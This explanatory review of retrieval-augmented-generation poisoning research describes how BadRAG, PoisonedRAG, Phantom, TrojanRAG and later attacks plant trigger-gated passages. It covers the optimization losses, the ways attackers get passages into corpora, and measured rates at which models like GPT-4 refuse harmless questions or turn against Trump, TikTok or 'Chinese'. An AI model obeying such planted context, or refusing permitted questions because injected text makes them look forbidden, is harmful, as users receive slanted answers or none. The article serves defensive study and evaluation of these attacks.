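# BadRAG: poisoned passages that retrieval-augmented generation returns only for trigger terms

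## How planted documents can change a language model's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection for each question, and a language model uses them to answer. In the BadRAG attack, an attacker plants a few passages in the collection that the system fetches only when a question contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. These passages lead the model to refuse to answer or to give a slanted answer.

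Xue, Zheng and colleagues reported in *BadRAG* (June 2024) that, with ten planted passages, the system retrieved at least one of them for 98.2% of questions containing the trigger. In one version of the attack, GPT-4's refusals rose from 0.01% to 74.6% of targeted questions. In another, its negative answers about Donald Trump rose from 0.22% to 72%. The ten passages made up 0.04% of the corpus by the paper's count, which implies a corpus of about 25,000 passages. That is far fewer than the 2.7 million that come with Natural Questions, one of the test datasets, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia text.

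### One question through a RAG system

Take a question from Natural Questions: who wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible? Before anyone asks it, a model called the retriever has turned every passage in the corpus into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector as well and scores every passage against it:

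score(q, p) = sim(E_q(q), E_p(p))

Here q is the question, p is a passage, E_q and E_p are the encoders that produce their vectors (sometimes the same model), and sim is a similarity measure. The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, where k is often 5. It puts them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages, then sends the prompt to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. If this works, the answer is the composer's name.

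No step in this sequence checks who wrote a passage or why. A passage needs only a high score to be included, so the way the system computes that score matters.

The dot product and cosine similarity are two common ways to compare a question's vector with a passage's. The dot product multiplies the lengths of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, so a longer vector can score higher. Cosine similarity uses only the cosine. Suppose the question's vector has length 1, passage A's vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.6 with the question's, and passage B's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The dot product ranks A first, at 1.2 to 0.9, even though B's vector is closer to the question's in direction. Cosine similarity ranks B first, at 0.9 to 0.6. An attacker who can shape a passage's vector can therefore raise its score through both direction and length under the dot product,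 which Xue and colleagues used, but only through direction under cosine similarity.

### Poisoning for nearly any question

Corpus poisoning means planting passages to change what a system retrieves or answers. BadRAG had two main predecessors, which are at opposite extremes in how many questions a planted passage can affect.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to create passages that would be retrieved for nearly all questions. They started from an ordinary passage and swapped its tokens (words or pieces of words) over 5,000 steps to raise its average score against a set of sample questions. Against Contriever, a freely available retriever, a single such passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of Natural Questions queries not used in the optimization. Ten passages covered 98.1%. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs of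 questions and passages were much more resistant. One passage reached their top 20 for at most 1% of questions, and the attackers needed 500 passages to exceed 50% on every model.

The poisoned passages worked well on new subjects. When fifty passages were optimized on Natural Questions, at least one reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in a financial dataset. Passages optimized for one retriever rarely worked on another, with a success rate below 0.5% between closely related retrievers and zero between model families. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, never returned them.

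The token swapping produced mostly gibberish, and Zhong and colleagues did not test how it would affect a generator's output. Others found that it had very little effect. In a later comparison on Natural Questions, passages of this kind filled 99% of the top-five places but produced the attacker's chosen answer 1% of the time.

### PoisonedRAG: one question, one wrong answer

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) aimed each planted text at one question and one wrong answer, both chosen in advance. In their running example, a user asks who the CEO of OpenAI is and is told it is Tim Cook.

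They derived two conditions for success. The retrieval condition requires the text to land in the top-k for the target question. The generation condition requires the generator to give the target answer when it has that text alone as context. The two can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question scores superbly but contains no answer, and it worked 3% of the time on Natural Questions. A persuasive false paragraph with nothing added to help retrieval worked 69% of the time there and 57% on MS MARCO, a dataset built from Bing searches, because genuine passages often outranked it. (On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several texts, the bare paragraph was enough.)

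PoisonedRAG therefore joins two parts. For the part that does the persuading, the attacker has a language model write a short passage in support of the wrong answer, checks that a model reading it gives that answer, and tries again if it does not. Between one and three attempts were enough on average. The part that secures retrieval depends on what the attacker knows:

- In the black-box version the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and simply places the target question in front, since no text resembles a question more than the question itself.
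- In the white-box version the attacker can inspect the retriever's parameters, and tunes the front part token by token to push the score higher.

Neither version requires a look at the corpus or at the generator.

Zou and colleagues tried this on 100 questions from each of the three datasets, planting five texts per question among 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine ones. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions that receive the response the attacker wanted) ranged from 90% to 99%, and both versions reached 97% on Natural Questions. Switching from dot product to cosine similarity made little difference; the largest drop was seven points, for the white-box version on MS MARCO.

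Having five planted texts for the five places in the top-k gave the attacker an advantage, because the generator often received no other passages. Success was lower when genuine passages held most of the places. A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), allows the attacker only one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

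An independent rerun of PoisonedRAG found success rates well below the original figures. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran PoisonedRAG's own code in their RAG Security Bench (RSB), which covers 13 such attacks. On Natural Questions, the black-box version succeeded 62% of the time and the white-box version 64%. The planted texts still took 96% of the top-five retrieval places. The success rates were lower because GPT-4o-mini, the small and cheap model RSB used to write the false passages, often failed to produce a convincing one within the permitted number of tries.

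With GPT-4.1 as the writer, the attack's success rate rose to 84–86% for three of the four generators tested. The fourth, GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time in the black-box version and 70% in the white-box version. The choice of writer does not explain the whole gap between the two teams' results. With GPT-4 as both writer and generator, Zou and colleagues had reported 97% and 99% for these versions, while Zhang and colleagues got 80% and 63%. The teams used different target questions, scoring measures and ways of judging an answer, any of which may have contributed. Taken together, the results support the claim that the attack succeeds on most targeted questions, but not that it is almost certain to succeed.

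### Does rewording the question defeat it?

Xue and colleagues presented BadRAG partly as a fix for a weakness in PoisonedRAG. They argued that a PoisonedRAG passage made for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" will fail if the user asks who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI.

PoisonedRAG had already run that test and illustrated it with almost the same pair of sentences. It used GPT-4 to rephrase each target question five ways, left the planted texts unchanged, and measured the attack success rate again. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini as the rephraser. The table gives PoisonedRAG's attack success rate before and after rephrasing.

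| Dataset | Zou and colleagues, black-box | Zou and colleagues, white-box | Zhang and colleagues, black-box | Zhang and colleagues, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% → 87% | 97% → 93% | 62% → 62% | 64% → 63% |
| HotpotQA | 99% → 93% | 94% → 86% | 81% → 79% | 79% → 80% |
| MS MARCO | 91% → 79% | 90% → 81% | 81% → 73% | 78% → 65% |

The largest loss from rewording is 13 points, so the criticism is wrong as stated. We would expect roughly this from a retriever that compares meanings, because a paraphrase gets a vector close to the original's and the planted text stays near both. Rewording had a larger effect in a chat system that Zhang and colleagues built, which rewrites each new question using the conversation so far. Several kinds of poisoning attack became less effective, which the researchers attributed to the rewriting.

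PoisonedRAG affects a targeted question and its paraphrases, but not other questions on the same subject. Zou and colleagues checked 1,000 questions they had not targeted and found planted texts among the results for 0.3% of them in the black-box version and 0.9% in the white-box version. This supports their claim that the attack leaves other users undisturbed, but it also means that someone who wants to slant every answer about a politician would have to guess each question in advance and plant texts for it.

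In BadRAG, an attacker plants passages meant to be retrieved for any question that contains a trigger term and for no others. With "Trump" as the trigger, a request to analyze Trump's immigration policy retrieves them, but the same request about Biden does not. The attacker edits each passage until it scores high against questions with the trigger and low against the rest. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) class such attacks as test-time backdoors, to distinguish them from backdoors that an attacker trains into a model's parameters.

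Interest has grown in attacks aimed at future questions or stored records that the attacker cannot list beforehand. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks, and 31 of them involve such targets. Of 56 papers on defenses, two address them.

### What the attacker needs

In BadRAG's threat model, the attacker can add a small number of passages to the corpus and has white-box access to the retriever, which means they can inspect its parameters. The attacker knows nothing about the generator and changes neither the retriever nor the generator.

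BadRAG needs white-box access to the retriever, which attackers can often get because many RAG systems use retrievers that anyone can download, such as Contriever. An attacker can tune passages against a local copy, publish them, and wait for someone who uses the same retriever to collect them. But the attacker has to pick the right retriever. The passages that Zhong and colleagues made were useless against any other model family. If BadRAG's passages behave the same way, operators can remove much of the danger by keeping their choice of retriever private.

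The assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the generator is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The refusal attack that Xue and colleagues describe begins by probing which safety topics the target model reacts to, so the attacker needs some access to the model or a good guess about it.

The papers describe several ways to get poisoned passages into a corpus. Anyone can post on Wikipedia or Reddit, and others bundle that text into datasets that RAG developers download. Commercial data collectors can also pass poisoned text along. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and they add that an insider could write to a company's private document store. For assistants that search the live web, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points to pages that the public can edit or comment on and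 that recur across related searches. An attacker can find these pages with an ordinary search engine.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Planted web pages have already changed the answers of deployed assistants, through cruder methods than any in these papers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from a pro-Russian network called Pravda. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers and that seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles. The citations suggest that the chatbots fetched the articles when asked, rather than recalling them from training. The network relied on volume, publishing 3.6 million articles in 2024.

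In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. According to his account, reprinted in the Namibian Sun, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. In a Scientific American interview about the stunt, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cited a study suggesting that companies profit from the same weakness. It found that in about 44% of cases where a user wanted the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

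Neither Germain's account nor the report on Pravda describes a trigger or tuning against a retriever. Germain's page came up because hardly anything else on the web addressed the question. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies this situation using 90 invented narratives on topics where a model's web search finds little or nothing.

RSB gives a rough measure of how much an attacker gains when the corpus lacks correct texts on the target question. Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per target question to the Natural Questions corpus, each starting with the question so that it would rank well, and the success rate of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%. With thirty correct texts, it fell to 3%.

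## Making a passage appear only when the trigger is present

BadRAG's attacker cannot change the retriever, so the attack depends on the wording of the planted passage. Xue and colleagues produce this wording with a method they call contrastive optimization on a passage (COP).

### Contrastive optimization on a passage

The attacker picks a topic and uses as triggers the terms that come up most often in news coverage and Wikipedia entries about it. For the Republican Party, the paper's examples include "Trump", "Red States" and "Pro-Life".

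The attacker then takes a set of ordinary questions and makes a copy of each with a trigger inserted. For instance, the copy of the question about the Mission: Impossible theme song would contain "Red States". The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference between a passage's scores on them comes from the trigger.

COP rates a candidate passage with a loss, a number that the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

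L = average over q in Q of −log [ exp(s(q ⊕ τ)) / ( exp(s(q ⊕ τ)) + Σ exp(s(qᵢ)) ) ]

- Q is the set of ordinary questions, and q is one of them.
- τ is the trigger, and q ⊕ τ is the question q with the trigger inserted.
- s(q) is the dot product of the question's vector and the candidate passage's vector, or E_q(q) · E_p(p_a), where p_a is the candidate.
- The sum Σ runs over all the questions qᵢ in Q, none of which contains the trigger.

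The exponential makes every score positive and magnifies the gaps between them. The fraction is the triggered question's share of the total. When that share is close to 1, its negative logarithm is close to 0.

Suppose a passage scores 2 against a triggered question and 1, 1 and 0 against three clean ones. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, so the triggered question's share is 7.39/13.83, or 0.53, and the loss is about 0.63. If editing the passage raises the triggered score to 4 and lowers the clean scores to 0, the share is 54.6/57.6, or 0.95, and the loss falls to about 0.05.

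The loss compares a planted passage's scores on different questions and does not include the genuine passages in the corpus. Retrieval ranks all the passages by their scores on a single question, so a planted passage with a very small loss can still miss the top-k if enough genuine passages score higher. Only a test on a real corpus can show whether this happens.

To lower the loss, the attacker starts with a row of blank placeholder tokens and changes one token at a time. At each step, the attacker picks a position at random and uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in that token's vector, to estimate which replacement would lower the loss most. This takes much less computation than running the retriever on every word in its vocabulary. Computing the gradient requires the retriever's parameters, so BadRAG needs white-box access. The attacker puts the resulting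 meaningless string in front of the readable text intended for the generator.

### From one trigger to a whole topic

A topic can have dozens of triggers, and Xue and colleagues used 40 for Donald Trump. Questions that contain different triggers have vectors that point in different directions, but a passage has only one vector. If the triggers' directions were all at right angles, the highest cosine similarity a passage could have with every trigger at once would be 0.71 for two triggers and 0.16 for forty. Terms from a single topic are closer together than that, but a passage that has to match all of them still matches each one less closely than it could if it only had to match that one.

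The obvious alternative is one passage per trigger, which works well but means planting as many passages as there are triggers. Xue and colleagues noticed that the passages made for some triggers had similar vectors, and they used this to reduce the number:

1. They run COP separately for each trigger.
2. They group the resulting passages by their vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method.
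3. For each group, they start from the passage at its center and run COP again, this time for all of the group's triggers together. In the loss, the average of exp(s(q ⊕ τ)) over those triggers replaces the single triggered term.

With ten planted passages, the merged version succeeded on 98.2% of triggered questions and plain COP on 29.6%. Plain COP rose to 67.8% with 50 passages, but only to 71.5% with 200.

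The clustering probably matters because the merged loss can be low even when a passage fails for one of its triggers. One large exponential can dominate the average. If a passage scored 5 with one trigger, 0 with another and 0 against three clean questions, the loss would be about 0.04, lower than in the good example above, even though the second trigger had no effect. Grouping triggers whose passages already resemble each other makes such an uneven result less likely.

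### How often the retriever returned the passages

Xue and colleagues tested three retrievers. Contriever was trained without labelled question-passage pairs, while DPR was trained on Natural Questions and ANCE on MS MARCO. The third dataset, SQuAD, has questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each cell gives the percentage of questions for which a planted passage ranked first, then the percentage for which at least one ranked in the top ten.

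| Retriever | Questions | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | with trigger | 98.2 / 99.9 | 98.7 / 99.1 | 99.8 / 100 |
| Contriever | clean | 0.21 / 0.43 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.54 |
| DPR | with trigger | 13.9 / 16.9 | 22.8 / 35.7 | 21.6 / 42.9 |
| DPR | clean | 0 / 0.11 | 0 / 0.29 | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| ANCE | with trigger | 61.6 / 74.9 | 16.3 / 29.6 | 63.9 / 81.5 |
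| ANCE | clean | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.35 |

The paper's headline figure of 98.2% comes from Contriever, the most vulnerable of the three retrievers and also the easiest to attack in tests by Zhong and colleagues. DPR and ANCE were each hardest to attack on the dataset they had been trained on. A retriever trained on questions like those its users ask may therefore be less vulnerable to this attack than the headline figure suggests.

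Clean questions usually far outnumber triggered ones, so even a low clean rate can account for most of a planted passage's appearances. Suppose one question in a thousand mentions the trigger. At Contriever's rates on Natural Questions, over 100,000 questions a planted passage would rank first about 98 times when the trigger was present and about 210 times when it was absent. About two thirds of its appearances would be on questions the attacker was not targeting, which gives an operator more chances to notice it.

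The clean questions were also an easy test, because they came from ordinary datasets and most have nothing to do with American politics. A harder test would use questions that lack the trigger but cover a closely related subject, like the Biden request in Xue and colleagues' own example. They report no rate for such questions. The paper therefore shows that the passages are rarely retrieved for unrelated questions, but not how often a passage tuned for Trump would be retrieved for questions about Biden, Congress or immigration.

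The triggered questions in the table were also artificial, because the researchers inserted terms at random into dataset questions. For a real question about Trump, a poisoned passage would have to outrank genuine passages about Trump. A question about a film theme with "Red States" inserted probably has few such competing passages, so the table may overstate success on questions that people actually ask.

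The paper says the planted passages make up 0.04% of the corpus, but that figure does not fit Natural Questions, the dataset behind the 98.2%. Ten passages are 0.04% of SQuAD's 23,215, and of a collection of about 22,700 passages that the paper uses for open-ended questions, but only about 0.0004% of Natural Questions. The sizes listed in the paper suggest that the researchers searched the full Natural Questions collection, in which case the attack needed only about a hundredth of the share they reported. If they searched a reduced collection instead, the planted passages had far fewer competitors than the dataset's name implies.

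### Phantom: one document and one trigger

A second team developed a very similar attack at about the same time. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, plant a single document for a single trigger, typically the name of a brand or a celebrity. They also pair questions with triggered copies and swap tokens by gradient, but they use a simpler loss:

L = average over q in Q of [ s(q) − s(q ⊕ τ) ]

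The difference loss is the average clean score minus the average triggered score. The first set of toy scores above gives 0.67 − 2, or −1.33, and the second gives 0 − 4, or −4. Because the loss averages the clean scores, one clean question with a high score counts no more than several with slightly raised scores. With a triggered score of 3, clean scores of 3, 0 and 0 produce the same difference loss as 1, 1 and 1. COP's loss is 0.74 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, so it penalizes the outlier more.

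Chaudhari and colleagues tested Phantom on real MS MARCO questions that already contained the trigger, 25 at a time, which answers one of the doubts about BadRAG's tests. With Contriever, the planted document missed the top five for between 0% and 10.7% of questions, depending on the trigger. The other retrievers were again harder to attack. The document missed the top five for 29% to 62% of questions with DPR and for 7% to 48% with a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO.

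In BadRAG's tests, repeating the trigger many times never got a passage into the top five, so the text had to be optimized. Longer optimized strings worked better: for the trigger "Xbox", a 32-token string failed 82% of the time and a 128-token string failed 4% of the time. A passage planted this way therefore contains a long stretch of gibberish.

Some words cannot serve as triggers. A trigger must move a question's vector far enough that some passage vector can rank above the kth-ranked passage for every question with the trigger and for no question without it. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 candidates, and only around half led to more than one successful retrieval. The distance between the average vector of questions with the word and the average of those without it predicted fairly well which words would work. BadRAG's results on a few prominent political and commercial topics may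 therefore not extend to every term an attacker might choose.

Phantom also provides the closest available evidence on whether keeping the retriever secret would protect a system. A passage tuned for Contriever reached the top five for 16% of questions with the further-trained version of Contriever, and for none with DPR or ANCE. When the corpus changed instead, a passage made with MS MARCO questions still reached the top five every time on Natural Questions. The team then attacked Chat with RTX, NVIDIA's program for answering questions from the files on a user's computer, without knowing which retriever it used. In their example with the trigger "Xbox", a passage tuned for Contriever still came first. They used a small collection of gaming articles and reported no success rate, but the result shows that secrecy can fail.

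### The rerun under two similarity measures

Zhang and colleagues reran both attacks in RSB. For each dataset they sampled 500 questions, removed those that the unpoisoned system already answered with "I don't know", and kept 100 of the rest. They counted an attack as successful when the system answered "I don't know". They used Contriever to retrieve five passages and GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, and averaged the results of five runs. By default they used cosine similarity, whereas Xue and colleagues had used the dot product. After poor results, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the dot product on three of the five datasets.

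| Dataset | BadRAG, cosine | BadRAG, dot product | Phantom, cosine | Phantom, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35% | 81% | 0% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 30% | 77% | 0% | 97% |
| MS MARCO | 6% | 72% | 0% | 97% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |
| SQuAD | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

Retrieval accounts for most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval with an F1-score, which is 1 when the top five results are exactly the planted texts. On Natural Questions, switching from cosine similarity to the dot product raised BadRAG's score from 0.37 to 0.72 and Phantom's from 0 to 0.95. The studies also used different versions of the SQuAD corpus. RSB's has 5.25 million passages, over 200 times as many as the BadRAG paper's.

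These results are hard to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' claim that BadRAG does not rely on long vectors. They argue that questions sharing a trigger are already close together, so a passage can match them by direction, and they plot the lengths of planted and genuine vectors to show that they overlap. But if a genuine passage outranks a planted one under cosine similarity and loses to it under the dot product, the planted passage must have the longer vector, because the question's vector is the same in both comparisons. If Zhang and colleagues used the same planted passages in both tests, many of those passages ranked highly under the dot product because of their vectors' length.

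Both losses encourage this outcome, because lengthening the passage's vector can lower them. If the vector in the first toy example doubles in length without changing direction, the scores go from 2 against 1, 1 and 0 to 4 against 2, 2 and 0. COP's loss drops from 0.63 to 0.25, although every cosine is unchanged. Phantom's loss falls from −1.33 to −2.67, and it can keep falling for as long as the vector grows. This might explain why Phantom did so well under one measure and failed completely under the other. The plot by Xue and colleagues could still be accurate, since a vector can be longer than those of the passages it competes with most closely without being unusually long for the corpus as a whole.

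However, Zhang and colleagues do not state which similarity measure they tuned the benchmark's passages for. If they tuned them for the dot product and then tested them under cosine similarity, the low figures show only that such passages work poorly under a different measure. An attacker who knew that a system used cosine similarity would tune for it and might do much better. If Zhang and colleagues tuned separately for each measure, cosine similarity is a real obstacle to both attacks. It is safest to conclude that BadRAG works against Contriever with the dot product, and that its strength against a system using cosine similarity is unknown.

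RSB also lists a 35% success rate for BadRAG with ANCE as the retriever, but the retrieval score is 0.00, so the planted passages had almost no part in it. Phantom has the same two figures. These successes were most likely refusals, since Zhang and colleagues mention that inserting a trigger often made the model answer "I don't know" even without an attack. They had screened out such questions, but their default retriever was Contriever, and a question that passes the screening with one retriever can fail it with another.

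BadRAG and Phantom almost always failed when the corpus contained good answers. Five added texts per question had cut black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate to 11% under cosine similarity. With the same texts, BadRAG succeeded 1% of the time and Phantom never did, even with the dot product. Each added text repeats its question word for word, so it matches that question more closely than a passage written for every question with a given trigger can. Few real collections answer users' questions in their exact wording, so this test is the hardest case for the attack.

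### Changing the trigger or the retriever instead

BadRAG and Phantom treat both the trigger and the retriever as fixed. Two other attacks each relax one of these constraints, which makes retrieval easier but requires more from the attacker in other ways.

AgentPoison was designed for AI agents that look up past examples in a memory, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it for RSB. It searches for a trigger string that pulls any question containing it toward the same region of the vector space, so that one planted text can match them all. Under cosine similarity, where BadRAG struggled, AgentPoison succeeded on 99% of Natural Questions queries and on all of those from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. This suggests that the direction of the vectors alone is enough when the attacker can choose the trigger freely. The drawback is that the optimized string isn't ordinary speech, so somebody has to put it into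 the question, whereas a user who asks about Trump will set off BadRAG by accident. AgentPoison's success rate on Natural Questions also fell to 5% when the corpus contained five correct texts per question.

In *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains the retriever. Like COP, this attack uses a contrastive loss, but it adjusts the retriever's parameters instead of the words of a passage. The trained retriever links the triggers to planted texts and behaves normally on other questions. The triggers can be odd letter strings that only the attacker would type, or common phrases such as "Can you tell me?" that users type without knowing they are triggers. The planted texts can be fluent throughout because they need no tuned string to be retrieved.

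This works only if the victim installs the attacker's retriever. Zhang and colleagues consider this often unrealistic and left such attacks out of RSB. Cheng and colleagues, however, argue that people download RAG components from third-party platforms. Using an untampered retriever from a trusted source protects an operator from TrojanRAG but not from BadRAG, which was designed to work with such a retriever.

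## Turning a retrieved passage into a refusal or a slanted answer

Once the retriever has returned a planted passage, the generator still has to act on it, and GPT-4 mostly did not when Xue and colleagues tried the obvious wording. A planted instruction to ignore the context produced refusals 2.38% of the time, and passages written to be hostile to Donald Trump made only 4.19% of answers negative. BadRAG instead uses Alignment as an Attack, which uses the model's safety training to produce refusals, and Selective-Fact as an Attack, which uses real articles to slant answers.

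### Refusals from the model's own caution

As part of alignment, developers train language models to decline some requests, such as those that would expose private information or produce abuse. In Alignment as an Attack, the attacker finds out which kinds of content the target model handles cautiously, picks one, and writes a short passage that makes the retrieved context look like that kind of content. In the paper's main example, which concerns privacy, the model treats the material as confidential and declines to answer, even though the user's question and the genuine passages are harmless.

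Xue and colleagues suggest that the plain instruction may have failed because the model overlooked it among the other retrieved text, or because training led the model to disregard instructions inside documents. A passage that falsely makes the context look private doesn't need to include an instruction, because the model refuses under rules it already has.

The table gives the share of triggered questions that each model refused, followed by its accuracy without and with the attack. Without the attack, no model refused more than 0.28% of questions.

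| Generator | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.6% refused; accuracy 92.6% → 19.1% | 72.9%; 91.6% → 22.8% | 71.7%; 87.0% → 21.1% |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 82.9%; 64.1% → 6.0% | 84.1%; 75.9% → 5.7% | 86.7%; 68.1% → 5.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.5%; 92.0% → 0.9% | 98.1%; 94.8% → 1.0% | 99.8%; 87.2% → 0.02% |

GPT-4 lost accuracy mostly because it refused to answer. On Natural Questions, it still answered about a quarter of the triggered questions, and it got three quarters of those right, assuming no refusal was counted as correct.

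The figures without the attack come from questions that lack the trigger, and RSB's results showed that a trigger alone can make a model decline to answer. The failed instruction serves as a check on this effect. Xue and colleagues' comparison implies that they tested it with the same triggers and the same meaningless strings. If so, the triggers, strings and failed instruction together produced only 2.38% refusals and left GPT-4's accuracy at 89.3%, so nearly all of the 74.6% refusal rate must come from the content of the passage's readable part.

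Xue and colleagues attribute Claude 3's very high refusal rate to its being more aligned than the other two models, but they did not test this. The three models come from three companies and differ in many ways besides safety training, including how heavily they rely on retrieved text. The paper also has no separate measure of alignment to compare with the refusal rates. A proper test would compare versions of one model with more and less safety training.

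There is some reason to doubt the explanation. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes a related attack in which a single "blocker" document makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. It found that existing safety and trustworthiness metrics do not measure how well a model resists such documents, so a model's general safety record may predict its behavior here poorly. The paper left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions rather than rewordings of one. BadRAG's results suggest that a handful of passages can block a whole class, at least when the questions share a known term and the attacker can inspect the retriever.

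### Do newer models still refuse?

All three generators in the BadRAG paper are now old, and developers have since worked on getting models to ignore instructions in retrieved text and to make fewer needless refusals. The best evidence on newer models comes from related attacks.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called MutedRAG. Its planted texts direct the model away from the user's question and toward a request that any safety-trained model would refuse, so the user gets no answer. In the attack's black-box version, GPT-4 refused 79.3% of the targeted HotpotQA questions but only 25.4% of those from Natural Questions and 24.6% from MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, the rate was only 26.8% even among questions for which the planted texts were retrieved, so failed retrieval doesn't explain the low rate. HotpotQA may be easier to disrupt. Before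 any attack, the system failed to answer 43% of its questions, compared with 13% for each of the other two datasets. The team removed those questions, but many of the ones they kept may have been questions the system could barely answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, reran MutedRAG on nine models. On Natural Questions, it made Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, refuse 74.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refuse 5.6% of the time. The retriever returned the planted text for 94.4% of the questions put to GPT-5.2, so the model usually received the text and mostly answered anyway. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Ministral-3-8B, a late-2025 model about the same size as Llama-3-8B, refused 8.7% of the time.

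Their own attack, TabooRAG, showed the opposite pattern. It uses no instructions, only context that makes a harmless question look risky to answer.

| Attack | Generator | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MutedRAG | Llama-3-8B | 74.8% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| MutedRAG | GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| TabooRAG | Llama-3-8B | 61.6% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| TabooRAG | GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

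These figures are averages over five runs with 200 questions per dataset, excluding questions the model could not answer even without an attack. The attacker tuned one document per question on a stand-in system, then planted it without ever querying the target system. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the older and much smaller Llama on every dataset. The retriever returned the TabooRAG document for 82.4% of the Natural Questions queries and 70.6% of the MS MARCO queries. These rates are only slightly higher than the refusal rates, so GPT-5.2 usually refused once it had the document.

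Documents tuned on Llama-3-8B alone caused refusals in 83.3% of cases on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues think the attack transfers because developers train their models to avoid much the same categories of risk. A simpler explanation that would also fit the result is that models tend to treat whatever they retrieve as true.

Li and colleagues did not test BadRAG, whose passages have something in common with both attacks. Like TabooRAG's documents, they make material look off-limits, but they repeat the same short claim for every question, while each TabooRAG document is about one question. Results for WDoS, a third attack in the comparison, suggest that this difference may matter. WDoS puts an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning about the specific question, and GPT-5.2 refused 87.7% of HotpotQA questions under this attack, even though MutedRAG's cruder instructions had almost no effect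 there. BadRAG's 74.6% refusal rate for GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of how its passages would affect a newer model, but the idea behind them, that a model will refuse if the context looks forbidden, still holds.

A refusal is easier to notice than a fluent answer that never commits to anything. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) induced such answers with a success rate above 79% and open refusals below 15%.

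### Slanted answers from real articles

In Selective-Fact as an Attack, the attacker collects real news articles that are unfavorable (or favorable) to a subject, keeps the most useful ones, and adds the string produced by COP to the start of each. Nothing in the articles has to be false. Xue and colleagues chose real articles because they expected models to discount text that looks fabricated or abusive, and the 4.19% result for specially written hostile passages is consistent with that. They also suggest that real articles are persuasive because the model probably saw them in training, but they did not test this.

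The researchers tried the method on three subjects: Donald Trump, TikTok and "Chinese", which the paper treats as a topic about race. ChatGPT wrote 300 open-ended questions for each subject. These are more realistic than the questions in the refusal tests, which came from datasets and had triggers inserted. ChatGPT then rated each answer's sentiment toward the subject from −5 to +5. The table shows the share of negative answers before and after the researchers planted ten passages.

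| Generator | Donald Trump | TikTok | "Chinese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22% → 72.0% | 3.01% → 79.2% | 0% → 29.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.46% → 67.2% | 4.31% → 83.9% | 0.16% → 36.9% |
| Claude 3 | 0.03% → 52.5% | 3.27% → 76.1% | 0% → 17.2% |

Steering answers in the positive direction also worked, though the possible increase was smaller because many answers were already positive. The share of GPT-4's answers that were positive rose from 65.5% to 94.8% on Trump, from 61.9% to 91.0% on TikTok and from 51.6% to 95.2% on "Chinese".

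Any score below zero counts as negative, so an answer that mentions one criticism and scores −1 counts the same as a wholly hostile one at −5. If half of a model's answers fell from 0 to −1, the negative rate would rise by 50 percentage points while the average score fell by half a point. Xue and colleagues report no average scores, so the rise from 0.22% to 72% shows that most answers turned negative but not how negative they became. The answers remained usable. ChatGPT also rated their quality from 1 to 10, and GPT-4's average on Trump fell only from 7.56 to 7.31, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect anything.

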